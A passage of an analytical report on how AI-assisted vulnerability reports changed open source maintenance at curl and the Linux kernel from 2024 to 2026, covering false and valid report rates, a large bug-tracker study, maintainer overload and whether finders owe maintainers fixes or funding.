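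The Firefox results partly answer Stenberg, since Mythos found far more there than Opus 4.6 had. Firefox is also among the most thoroughly tested open source projects, so testing alone can't explain why Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and one in curl. Firefox is much larger, and Mozilla ran the model itself, while curl received the results of a single scan run by someone else. Several AI tools had also been checking curl's code for most of a year.

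Later events at curl weaken the reply further. By 12 June the project had eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the release that would fix the one from Mythos. Unless most of them were in new code, the May scan had missed them. curl was well tested, but it had far more flaws than the scan suggested.

This supports Stenberg's low opinion of that scan. It doesn't show that AI tools had reached their limit at curl, because the researchers sending reports by then were using AI extensively. In September, Anthropic's OSS Scanner found the high-severity flaw that led curl to bring forward a release. A single scan is a poor measure of what a model can find, especially when someone outside the project runs it.

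### Right about the code, wrong about security

Three of the five Mythos findings accurately described curl's code, but the curl team still called them false positives. Whether a program's misbehaviour is a vulnerability depends on what the project has promised, and to whom, as well as on the code.

Documentation can settle whether a crash counts as a vulnerability. Suppose a library function expects text that ends with a zero byte, and its manual tells programmers to check for that byte before calling the function. An agent can write a small program that passes text without the zero byte and makes the function read past the end of the memory block. A sanitizer will report a real crash, but the fault lies in the agent's program, which broke the rule in the manual.

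Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability also depends on the project's threat model. For example, a server might crash when a line in its configuration file is too long. If only the administrator can edit that file, an attacker gains nothing from the bug, because anyone who can edit the file could already switch the server off. The same bug is a vulnerability if a hosting company lets its customers edit the file, because one customer could take down everyone else's websites.

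Better validation can't remove this kind of mistake. The Mythos scan of curl checked every candidate by rereading the source code, and running the program would only have confirmed that curl behaves as documented.

In principle, a model can read the documentation too. Stenberg says one strength of AI tools is finding code that contradicts the comment beside it or the specification of a network protocol. But such a contradiction may not affect security, and often only a project's maintainers know its assumptions about attackers.

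One maintainer, quoted on Trail of Bits' website, wrote that other AI-generated reports usually describe a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model". Another praised the company for first discussing the project's earlier security reviews and which parts of the code had received less attention. Trail of Bits chose these comments to promote its programme, so they are weak evidence that the programme works. The complaint about other reports is more believable because it matches what happened at curl.

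The maintainers' verdict can also be disputed. A documented hazard can still harm users if the programmers who use a library overlook the warning, and it hardly matters to those users whose mistake it was. Calling such behaviour a false positive is also harder to justify when the documentation is hard to understand. Some of the 22 issues from the Trail of Bits review were cases of unclear documentation, which curl could fix by clarifying the text, without issuing a CVE.

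## How the mix of false and true reports changed from 2024 to 2026

By the time the Linux Foundation announced its grant on 17 March 2026, curl and the Linux kernel were getting fewer invented reports and many more accurate ones, though their maintainers did not say so plainly until the following weeks. Nobody has counted false and true reports across open source. The available evidence is maintainers' accounts of their own private inboxes and one large study of public bug trackers.

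### curl's reports over the winter

In May 2025, Stenberg had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. By December, both false and true ones were arriving in the same week. In *Daniel's week, December 13, 2025*, Stenberg (2025) counted six new reports, of which two were clearly slop and one was a real vulnerability. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then waiting for the next release. In *Daniel's week, December 20, 2025*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the team confirmed none of the twelve reports that came through HackerOne the following week, although good ones also arrived by email.

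The bounty ended on 31 January. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week, February 12, 2026* that reports had since become less frequent, but that slop had already reached the project's new address on GitHub. A month later, four days before the grant, he thought it "way too early" to draw conclusions and said only that slop "may" have dropped (*Daniel's week, March 13, 2026*). He also guessed there that the AI code analysers had by then found most of what they could find in curl.

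Three days after the grant, Stenberg was a little more confident. The team had ruled that four of that week's six reports were not vulnerabilities and was still discussing the other two, but obvious slop remained rarer than before the bounty ended (*Daniel's week, March 20, 2026*). By 18 April, reports were arriving every 20 hours on average, and Stenberg (2026) declared in *Daniel's week, April 18, 2026* that the time of large amounts of slop was over.

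Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* on 22 April that the reports had changed starting the day curl returned to HackerOne in March. The share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities had fallen below 5% in 2025 but was now 15 to 16%, slightly higher than before the AI slop.

That percentage comes from small numbers. curl was receiving six to ten reports a week that spring, so the seven weeks or so since 1 March would have brought about 45 to 75, and 15% of that is seven to eleven vulnerabilities. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, which would have been a record, but by November the team had confirmed 81, according to his *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts alongside it. The bounty had paid for about 87 in almost seven years.

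The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities only returned to its old level, but reports of ordinary bugs became much more common. They made up a fifth of all reports by April 2025 and averaged about 43% in 2026. Roughly 58% of reports in 2026 described a real problem in curl, either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, up from 35%.

About two in five reports still described no bug. curl was getting twice as many reports as in 2025, so it may have received about as many false ones as before, assuming that a fifth of the 2025 reports described ordinary bugs. Invented reports had nearly disappeared. The remaining false reports were mostly mistakes about real code, which is an improvement, but they still take maintainers' time.

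The confirmed share has also become harder to compare from one month to the next. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, or 11%, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. By then curl had raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and was turning down findings it might have accepted in the spring, so a lower confirmed share could now reflect stricter maintainers rather than worse reports.

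### The Linux kernel and an informal poll

Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer who appeared in the grant's press release, gave the best-known account of the change in an interview published on 26 March. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes him on a blog as saying that the kernel had been getting obviously wrong AI reports months earlier, which were "kind of funny" and did not worry anyone. Then "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". He said all open source projects were now getting real reports made with AI. His account puts the change in late February, within days of Stenberg's date.

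Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's private security list, said in a comment reproduced by Willison that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. He said that this rose to about ten a week over the past year, and that the whole increase was slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had been getting five to ten reports a day, most of them correct.

On those figures, slop made up at least 70% of the list's reports in 2025. In 2026 the list was getting 35 to 70 reports a week. Even if "most" means that barely more than half were correct, the list was getting about 18 true reports a week at the low end, roughly six times the total number it used to get. The number of false reports could also have risen since 2025. As at curl, the mix changed largely because many more true reports arrived, whether or not the number of false ones fell.

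Tarreau also described daily duplicates, in which two people reported the same bug, apparently using different tools. He said this had never happened before. The duplicates are modest evidence that the bugs were real. Two chatbots could invent the same flaw, but independent searches are more likely to turn up the same bug if it exists.

In the two kernel accounts, Tarreau dates the jump in volume to the start of the year, while Kroah-Hartman dates the improvement in quality to late February. Both could be right if the number of senders grew first and their tools improved a few weeks later. Kroah-Hartman says "something happened" but does not name a cause.

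Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the same trend. *High-Quality Chaos* lists 28 projects that had, counting curl itself, including Firefox, git, Python, Django, glibc and Wireshark. In *Daniel's week, April 11, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) called the poll "totally unscientific". The respondents were mostly people who follow Stenberg, who writes about this subject every week. Maintainers who were still receiving mostly slop, or no reports at all, had less reason to reply, and Stenberg did not say how many disagreed.

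The poll shows that the change was not limited to curl, which had abandoned its bounty and changed platforms twice. Ruby is also on the list, although HackerOne had named it in January as a project that paid for vulnerabilities without seeing a rise in reports like curl's. The wave of accurate reports therefore seems to have reached at least one project that the earlier slop had largely missed. But responses from 28 volunteers fall well short of supporting Kroah-Hartman's claim about *all* projects.

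### A study of 120,918 public bug reports

*Copilot or Culprit?*, the November 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, is the only large measurement that covers the whole period. The researchers took the 100 GitHub repositories with the most stars (user bookmarks) in each of eight programming languages. They kept the 376 that were still active and had between 500 and 4,000 issues since January 2024, drew 100 of them at random, and added the Linux kernel. The resulting sample contained 120,918 bug reports opened between January 2024 and September 2026.

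A language model, GLM 5.3, labelled each report for signs of AI use and for the maintainers' verdict (valid, invalid or uncertain). A second model, from DeepSeek, labelled every report again, and three people settled their disagreements, so a mistake that both models made could go uncorrected. The reviewers also checked 500 reports, but only for whether the first model could recognise a bug report, and they agreed with every label.

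AI played a visible part in 0.7% of the reports from 2024, 1.9% of those from 2025 and 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026. In most cases a person had run into the bug and used AI to diagnose it, suggest a fix or write it up. Reports of bugs that AI had discovered were very rare until 2026. The study found 23 in 2025 and 372 in the first nine months of 2026. The total number of bug reports hardly changed, so these public trackers had no surge like the one in curl's inbox.

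Among AI reports that maintainers had judged, the share they accepted as valid rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter, or almost 20 points a year, after adjusting for differences between projects and between kinds of AI use. The 95% confidence interval is 3.70 to 6.07 points a quarter, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the trend leaves out reports that maintainers never ruled on, and there were more of those each year. The undecided share of AI reports grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Suppose that out of 100 reports, maintainers accept 25, reject 25 and leave 50 undecided. The valid share of decided reports is then 50%. If maintainers instead leave ten of the rejected reports undecided, the share rises to 62.5%, although the reports are no better. The researchers think newer models filter out more false positives before anyone reports them. That is plausible, but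 some of the improvement may have come from maintainers ignoring more reports.

The figure also comes from fitting a straight line to eleven quarters, so it can show that reports improved over the period, but not whether they did so steadily or all at once in February 2026.

### What happened to the bugs that AI discovered

The 396 bugs that AI discovered are the group in the study most relevant to the surge in security reports. Maintainers left 62.37% of them undecided, a far higher share than in the other groups.

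| AI's part in the report | Reports | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI discovered the bug | 396 | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| AI helped a person report it | 2,508 | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Maintainers suspected AI | 96 | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| No known AI use | 117,918 | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

Raw percentages can mislead because some projects accept far more reports than others, so the researchers also compared reports within the same project and quarter. In that comparison, the valid rate for AI-discovered bugs was 10.92 points lower than for reports with no known AI use. Maintainers did not reject the AI discoveries significantly more often, so the lower rate does not prove that they are worse. Among decided reports, the remaining gap was 3.73 points, which could be due to chance.

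Of the 160 AI-discovered reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comment. The researchers suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a possible flaw that no user has run into, especially when there is no person to discuss it with. A report without a clear verdict may be true or false, so the researchers could not tell which for most of the AI-discovered bugs.

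Two of the study's examples show how much these reports vary in accuracy. In January 2026 a tool running Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent the Browser-use project ten findings, described as already reviewed to remove false positives. One was an attack that required control of a certain web address, which no outsider could change because it was a constant in the project's own code. In March someone using Claude correctly told OpenSSL that a check for missing encryption keys was backwards. The reporter admitted to not being an expert on the processor in question, but explained in a few lines what the code did and what the comment beside it said. The maintainer apologised and promised a fix and a test.

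Reports were more likely to be judged valid when AI had helped reproduce the bug, which supports asking reporters for reproducers. The link is real but imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.16 to 4.38 for the odds ratio. When AI had helped with the diagnosis, the odds of a valid verdict were 1.42 times as high. Among the AI-assisted reports where the researchers could identify how AI was used, a third involved help with writing, which made no detectable difference, and only about an eighth involved help with reproduction.

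The higher rejection rate for AI-made reproducers is based on only 34 that the researchers could firmly attribute to AI. Maintainers rejected eight of them. The difference from other reproducers is too large to put down to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The researchers also followed their own advice. They used AI and fuzzing to find bugs, reran every reproducer on the latest code, had colleagues check for misuse of the software, and named a person to answer questions. Of the 53 reports they sent, maintainers accepted 37 (70%), rejected two and had not yet decided on the other 14. The acceptance rate in the table is much lower, at 25.5%, but the comparison is hardly fair because fuzzing produces crashes, which are easier to confirm than a suspicion from reading code. Still, the result suggests that many of the undecided reports in the table lacked checking and a human contact, and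 may have been possible to confirm.

### Why the study and the maintainers describe different reports

curl's confirmed share and the study's valid share look like the same measurement, but "valid" in the study means that maintainers accepted a *bug*, of any kind. By that standard curl's figure for 2026 would be about 58%, not 15%. This happens to be close to the study's 61% for decided reports with AI involvement, though curl rules on every report and the projects in the study leave about half of theirs undecided.

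The study also used only public trackers, so it would have missed most of the private reports that Stenberg, Tarreau and Kroah-Hartman described. This probably explains why the total number of reports in the study stayed level while curl's doubled. Unlike people whose programs have crashed, people who ask an AI agent to search for vulnerabilities usually don't report to the public tracker.

That division began to break down after the study's last month. curl moved minor vulnerabilities to its public tracker on 26 October. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes new rules for the kernel that followed a month later. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that bugs found with AI now go through the kernel's public process without a period of secrecy, because people are finding the same ones so quickly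 that secrecy only delays the fix. If a later study finds a jump in AI-discovered bugs on public trackers, some of the increase will come from reports that would previously have gone to a private inbox.

It is also hard to tell which reports involve AI. The study put a report in the "no known AI use" group unless someone mentioned or suspected AI. This surely misses many people who didn't disclose that they used it, so 8.3% is best read as a minimum. Any hidden AI reports in the "no known AI use" group would also make the two groups look more alike than they are. Stenberg judges by a report's length and wording, which may lead him to include some people who merely write at length. By October, he thought that every recent report to curl had involved AI.

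Neither source provides much evidence about small projects. Half of the repositories in the study had more than 50,000 stars, and the limits on issue numbers excluded quiet projects as well as the very busiest. The projects in Stenberg's poll include some of the most widely used software in the world. A library with one maintainer and a few hundred users may have had a very different experience that spring, but there is no good evidence either way.

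### Which pressure dominated in March 2026

True reports had probably overtaken false ones at the kernel by the time of the announcement. The same change was under way at curl but not yet obvious, even to Stenberg. Many of the other projects in the poll had noticed it by mid-April. False reports still outnumbered true ones at Log4j in February, and Google's complaint in October about invalid submissions suggests that the change never reached some programmes.

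The articles that presented the grant as a response to slop accurately described 2025, and especially Log4j's experience that winter, but they were a few weeks out of date for two of the projects that journalists most often mention. This was understandable, because curl's lead developer had said the week before the announcement that it was too early to tell, and Kroah-Hartman's interview appeared nine days after it.

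The Linux Foundation had less excuse for being vague if Kroah-Hartman, whom its press release quotes, had already noticed the switch in late February. Still, the release's emphasis on real discoveries matches the reports kernel developers were receiving. Stenberg said, in a summary Willison quoted on 3 April, that an "AI slop tsunami" had become a "plain security report tsunami". By the end of April, curl was receiving so few invented reports that a grant programme set up in March only to filter them would have had little to do there.

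## Why correct reports also overload maintainers

By late spring 2026, curl was receiving almost no reports of invented vulnerabilities, yet its maintainers were busier than before. After a developers' meeting at the end of May, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Even when a report is correct, someone has to read, test and judge it, then fix the problem it describes.

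### When the work exceeds the hours

A project is overloaded when each week's reports take more hours to handle than its maintainers have for them. If *r* reports arrive each week, each takes *t* hours, and the maintainers have *A* hours a week for them, the project is overloaded when *rt* > *A*. The maintainers can then finish only *A*/*t* reports a week, so the backlog grows by *r* − *A*/*t* reports each week while those numbers hold.

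Suppose a team has 20 hours a week and each report takes four, so it can finish five a week. If seven arrive each week, two are left over. After a year, 104 are waiting, about 21 weeks of work. If the team took reports in order, it would reach a new one about 145 days after it arrived, long after the 90 days that Google's policy allows before publishing a flaw.

Delays start before a team reaches its limit, because reports don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, one person handles reports that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average number of reports waiting or in progress is *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of available hours that the reports take up. That average is four when *u* is 80% and 19 when it is 95%.

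Robinson's rough figure in Axios of two to eight hours per report gives these totals, starting from the old rate of two or three a week:

| Reports received | At two hours each | At eight hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three a week | 4 to 6 hours | 16 to 24 hours |
| Seven a week | 14 hours | 56 hours |
| 200 at once | 400 hours | 1,600 hours |

At the upper estimate, even the old rate could take more than half of a working week, which few volunteers can spare. Seven reports a week take between a third of a full-time job and well over one. A team with ten hours a week left after its ordinary reports would need 40 to 160 weeks to clear a one-time batch of 200.

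Producing findings costs far less than checking them. In his October slides, Stenberg quotes Contrast Security's example of an AI scan of a business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The half hour is an assumption and these were raw findings, but a more accurate tool wouldn't remove the cost of checking, because an engineer has to examine a finding to know whether it is true.

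### Why better reports did not bring relief

If 5% of 100 reports are confirmed, about curl's highest share in 2025, maintainers receive five vulnerabilities and 95 other reports. If the volume doubles and the confirmed share rises to 15.5%, the middle of the range Stenberg gave in April 2026, they receive 31 vulnerabilities and 169 other reports. Confirmed vulnerabilities rise about sixfold, but the other reports also rise by almost 80%. At twice the volume, the number of other reports would fall only if the confirmed share passed 52.5%.

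Many of the 169 would describe ordinary bugs, which the project also wants to fix. A confirmed vulnerability also needs an advisory and, as Stenberg points out, a search for when the bug entered the code. Suppose triage takes four hours per report and these later steps take another ten hours per confirmed vulnerability. The first 100 reports would need 450 hours, and the 200 better ones would need 1,110. The work would be about two and a half times as much for twice as many reports.

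Each confirmed flaw also adds work at release time. The curl team provides security fixes for three older versions, so it has to adapt its patches to older code that may differ from the current code. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week, October 16, 2026* that the October release needed 55 such patches.

AI-written reports often include a good reproducer, and Stenberg says producing one used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job. The fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. But in his October slides, Stenberg put the whole process at hours to days per issue and noted that higher-quality reports take more time. The team has no reason to stop reading a report that holds up at every step, and these reports now run to hundreds of lines.

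Even when a report includes a suggested patch, maintainers often have to write the fix themselves. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested patches. Stenberg found a few of the patches almost exactly right, but more often someone had to analyse the long report and write the fix. Because 41 of the 45 described real problems, there was a lot to fix, and eleven were still waiting almost two weeks later.

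*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar argument about code contributions, made by six authors writing for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They accept that better models may produce better code, but argue that people would still have to judge the larger number of submissions.

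### curl's workload in 2026

In September 2025 curl was getting three or four reports a week, by Stenberg's count. By late May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Halfway through the release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, a record that was later broken.

| curl release | Date in 2026 | CVEs | Circumstances |
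|---|---|---|---|
| 8.21.0 | Late June | 18 | Confirmed by 12 June, before the release |
| 8.22.0 | Early September | 10 | curl took no reports in July |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 | Six-week cycle instead of the usual eight |
| 8.24.0 | Due 9 December | 19 | Pending on 5 December |

Days after the October release, Stenberg set aside part of a Saturday to catch up on reports, but about ten new ones arrived each day that weekend and in the days after, he wrote in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). A full week at that rate would bring 70 reports, which would take 140 to 560 hours to handle by Robinson's figures. Seven people working 40 hours each have 280 hours, and most of curl's security team are not full-time.

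That week curl announced that it would handle minor vulnerabilities in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained, overloaded and "brought to the brink". He expected the change to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work each report needs.

Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, typically for 50 hours a week, and by May he was spending almost all his days on security reports. He described the pressure as mainly mental. The team could ignore the reports, but it feels responsible for software with perhaps thirty billion installations. A growing list of unchecked possible flaws weighs on its members. He was worried about his teammates and thought he might soon have to cut his own hours. One member left the security team in October, though Stenberg doesn't connect this with the reports.

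curl took all of July off from vulnerability reports, and its maintainers felt relieved within days, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. They also took holidays, which would have improved their mood anyway. But they returned to work that the reports had been keeping them from: reviewing proposed features that had been waiting, filling gaps in the documentation and working on neglected parts of the code.

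### One serious flaw among many minor ones

Most of this effort went into flaws that would harm few users. The curl team could quickly rate over 90% of the submissions of the last few years as below high severity. Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 vulnerabilities it claimed in November as low and one as medium, and the curl team then lowered the medium rating.

Many reports describe sequences of options that no real application is likely to use. Others describe a failure that would happen every time, so any programmer whose application triggered it would notice at once. Stenberg thinks issuing CVEs for these problems protects nobody and creates work for everyone who has to check whether a CVE affects them.

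The flaw that brought the October release forward was an exception, because a malicious server could use it to run code on the victim's machine. But the attacker's code has to fit into roughly 23 bytes, and *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) rates the chance of a successful attack as slim.

It was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023, and the release came two weeks early because of it. Even without it, the release would have been a lot of work, because the other 23 vulnerabilities also needed patches and advisories.

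A report like this arrives in the same inbox as hundreds of minor ones. The curl team confirmed it within hours, but at a project with a long backlog it might have waited for months. Sorting reports by their claimed severity helps a little. Stenberg has practically never seen a reporter understate a problem, so a team can fairly safely put off reports of minor flaws. On 5 December, curl postponed 25 new low-severity findings from Anthropic until after the release (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, December 5, 2026*). The team still has to examine every report that claims a serious flaw, and many of those claims are exaggerated.

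### Duplicates and reports that lead to more reports

A correct report may also duplicate one the project already has. In his October slides, Stenberg attributes the duplicates to more than one person running the same tools. While the reports are private, reporters can't see each other's. If five people report the same flaw, maintainers have to read, compare and answer five reports for one fix.

Stenberg thought that if curl had not asked Anthropic for its findings, other people would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. This is an argument for large scans that a project has agreed to.

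Fixing a flaw can also bring in new reports. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl publishes a set of CVEs, an "army of AI-using researchers" feeds them to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Big Sleep used the same technique, variant analysis, on SQLite, and now anyone can use it. Some of these reports are valuable because an incomplete fix can leave users exposed. But a team that works through its backlog faster also publishes more fixes for people to search, so extra hours may shorten the backlog less than the simple formula implies.

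### The Linux kernel

Kroah-Hartman published a chart in September 2026 that shows how many CVEs each kernel release fixes. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reads the chart as showing around 500 for version 6.9, roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) reports his figures for the number of CVEs the kernel project assigned. There were 9,787 in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 29 a day, compared with 2,667 in all of 2025, or about seven a day.

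These are counts of fixes rather than reports, so they leave out every duplicate and false report that maintainers had to read. They also depend on a broad definition as well as on how many flaws people find, because the kernel project can assign a CVE to any bug fix that addresses a weakness in confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most of the flaws are lower priority, often in old or obscure driver code, according to a Phoronix article quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026).

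The counts also don't show how many of the flaws AI found. When the project published 432 CVEs in two days in July, the link to AI was still speculation, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). But the timing fits the jump in correct reports that Tarreau described on the kernel's private security list.

The July batch also caused trouble for the people who run Linux. Jan Schaumann, chief information security architect at the internet company Akamai, argued that reviewing and patching each flaw was becoming impractical. He suggested updating all machines every week instead, though he acknowledged that large organisations have slow testing and contracts to honour. Kroah-Hartman, writing as Greg KH (2026) in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, answered that the kernel was not special and that all companies were having to reconsider their approach.

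One batch of findings shows how little may be left after triage. Kroah-Hartman obtained the data behind a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities, and went through it in a talk that the news site LWN covered. As Rupture Brief Tech relays the results, 26 were real bugs that needed attention, six of them duplicates, and another 15 were real but already fixed. Of the rest, 24 gave no detail beyond a crash, 14 were not bugs and three rested on fabricated data. (The categories add up to more than 79, which Kroah-Hartman blamed on the models' arithmetic.)

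After he removed the duplicates and the flaws outside the kernel's threat model, ten fixes remained. About half the batch described real bugs, but only one finding in eight led to a new fix. The kernel project merges slightly more than ten patches an hour, so the whole batch produced about an hour's worth of patches.

The kernel also has a large, less visible backlog. Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes, has recorded about 5,000 possible bugs in the code around those changes. Maintainers can search the database of these bugs, but nobody has time to look after it. Sashiko sometimes reports bugs that don't exist, so an unknown share of the 5,000 are false.

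### A survey on burnout

In October 2026 the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 open source contributors and maintainers. Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, funded it (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI*). Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated. The estimate was close to a third at projects with more than 50 contributors (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

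Maintainers of these larger projects ranked burnout as their main concern about AI-assisted work, while those of smaller projects ranked code quality first. The larger projects have more reviewers to share the work, but they also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, so the extra reviewers apparently did not keep up.

The survey is weak evidence about correct security reports because it asked about pull requests and collected people's estimates rather than counts. Zorz's article does not explain how the foundation chose its respondents or how many came from large projects, and people who feel overwhelmed may be more willing to answer such a survey. The category "low quality or AI-generated" is also vague. It would include good changes made with AI, but *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (Linux Foundation)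 calls the whole quarter of pull requests "AI slop". The survey does support the link between volume and exhaustion.

It also reports that people who use AI said the tools cut their review time by more than 40%. If that held for security reports, reviewing seven a week would take roughly 8 to 34 hours instead of 14 to 56. But the savings shrank as tasks became harder, and about a fifth of developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex ones. Deciding whether an unusual memory error counts as a vulnerability is probably one of the harder tasks.

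### Whether the wave will level off

Many people would call this overload a good problem to have, because the flaws were already in the software and attackers could have found them too. Stenberg agrees that every reported problem gets fixed and that curl becomes a better product. On this view, maintainers are working through decades of old mistakes, and there will be fewer left to find over time, as happened with fuzzing. A new fuzzer tends to find many bugs in a program at first, then fewer as developers fix the ones it can reach.

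Suppose a program contains 200 flaws that current tools can find, and people find a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. They will find 20 in the first month, 18 in the second and only five or six in the thirteenth. If real programs follow this pattern, maintainers mainly need help getting through a year or two of heavy reporting.

There are good reasons to doubt that it will go so smoothly. Fuzzers change little from month to month, but AI models keep improving, so the number of flaws they can find keeps growing. Stenberg guessed in March that AI analysers had found most of what they could find in curl, but he soon proved wrong. New code also brings new flaws, and curl merges about ten changes a day. The example also counts flaws rather than reports, and maintainers may have to handle several reports of each remaining flaw as more people search.

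The supply of trivial findings may be practically endless. Stenberg writes that programmers can combine libcurl's options and protocols in an "almost infinite" number of ways, and he expects people to keep using AI models to try them.

The comparison with fuzzing is less comforting than it sounds, because a program can still have many flaws after years of fuzzing, as the 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer showed. A different tool or person may find them.

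The evidence from curl is mixed. In the week to 21 November, curl received eight reports and confirmed none, which Stenberg (2026) called a somewhat more sensible rate in *Daniel's week, November 21, 2026*. New findings also tend to be less serious. The team confirmed four vulnerabilities a week in the six weeks before the October release (24 in total) and about two and a half a week in the nearly eight weeks since (19 in total). But since that release the team has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability and put off Anthropic's 25 latest findings, so the drop may not mean there are fewer flaws to confirm. In October, Stenberg expected no decrease for several months, although he thought the wave would probably slow eventually.

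The benefits also shrink as the findings become less serious. The October flaw was clearly worth the team's time, and one such discovery may justify many hours spent on minor reports. Time spent on a bug that no user has ever run into is harder to justify, especially if it would otherwise have gone into features that users want.

AI may also bring maintainers more help. By late November 2026, curl had merged code from over 200 people that year, more than in any previous year, and Stenberg thought that many of the newcomers had help from AI tools. Some send in fixes for reported bugs. Of the fourteen people with ten or more changes merged that year, five were new to the project. Stenberg welcomes the newcomers' contributions, but he now spends more time reviewing them. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time because the quality was uneven.

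## Whether those who find flaws owe maintainers fixes or money

The companies that paid for the March grant all sell AI tools or belong to groups that do, and several of them also send security reports to maintainers. It's FOSS wrote in its headline that the companies were paying to fix a problem their own tools had "helped create". In the foundation's own press release, Kroah-Hartman spoke of "the problem that AI tools are causing today". If these tools did help cause the problem, the grant may partly repay a debt to maintainers rather than be a gift.

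### Three ways to add to the load

An AI company can sell a chatbot that other people misuse, sell a security scanner, or search open source code and report what it finds. The company's control over what reaches maintainers differs a lot between these three cases.

A chatbot's maker bears some responsibility when someone reports a flaw the chatbot invented, even though the sender chose to submit the report and could have caught the mistake by trying the attack. Stenberg warned publicly in January 2024 that chatbots would produce more such reports, so their makers could foresee the misuse. They also had some power to prevent it, since invented reports to curl almost disappeared in spring 2026, probably in part because the models had improved.

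A company that sells a scanner knows that customers will use it to look for flaws, and charges them for it. The customers' software usually contains open source components, so some of the findings go to maintainers who never bought anything. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell such tools. In March 2026, the month of the grant, AWS began selling an agent that tests systems by attacking them, according to Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They argue that such agents spread responsibility across users, model providers, tool developers and others, whereas people could often trace the use of older tools to a particular person. But the seller still decides how the scanner works, including whether it tries to reproduce a flaw before showing it to anyone.

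A company that runs its own searches is solely responsible for the reports that result, because it chooses the projects, the number of reports and the date it sends them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of between seven and eight each. At Robinson's two to eight hours per report, maintainers would need 10,000 to 41,000 hours to handle them, or about 5 to 20 years of full-time work for one person. This estimate may be too high for reports that an outside firm has already checked, but it leaves out most of the work of fixing the flaws and releasing the fixes.

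"Helped create" is a fair description, but the It's FOSS article's example is the slop sent to curl, which came from people misusing chatbots. The companies are much more clearly responsible for the valid reports they send themselves. Nobody has measured what share of the total load those reports make up.

### The argument for a debt

The argument that finders owe maintainers something goes roughly like this:

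1. The finder's report makes work for volunteers who did not ask for it.
2. The finder gains from the report, through publicity or safer products.
3. The finder can afford to help.
4. Anyone who makes work for volunteers, gains from it and can afford to help owes them that help.
5. So the finder owes them patches or funding.

People rarely state premise 4, and it is too strong as it stands. A passer-by who tells a shopkeeper that the back door doesn't lock has made work for the shopkeeper. She may enjoy the thanks, and she may be rich, but few people would say she owes the shop a new lock.

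Now suppose that she stores her own goods in the shop without paying rent, tests every door in town each night, and will publish the address of any shop whose lock is still broken after 90 days. In this case it is much more plausible that she owes the shopkeeper something, because she depends on the lock herself, creates more work than any ordinary passer-by could, and sets the shopkeeper's deadline.

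The deadline matters especially for premise 1. Open source licences usually provide software "as is", so in principle a volunteer can ignore a report. Ignoring one is much harder when the finder will publish the flaw on a fixed date and users will blame the project if someone exploits it.

Premise 3 is true of Google but not of a student with a chatbot subscription. Someone who finds one flaw in their spare time may be as short of money and time as the maintainer, so the argument can only apply to finders with money or staff.

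### FFmpeg and a video game from 1995

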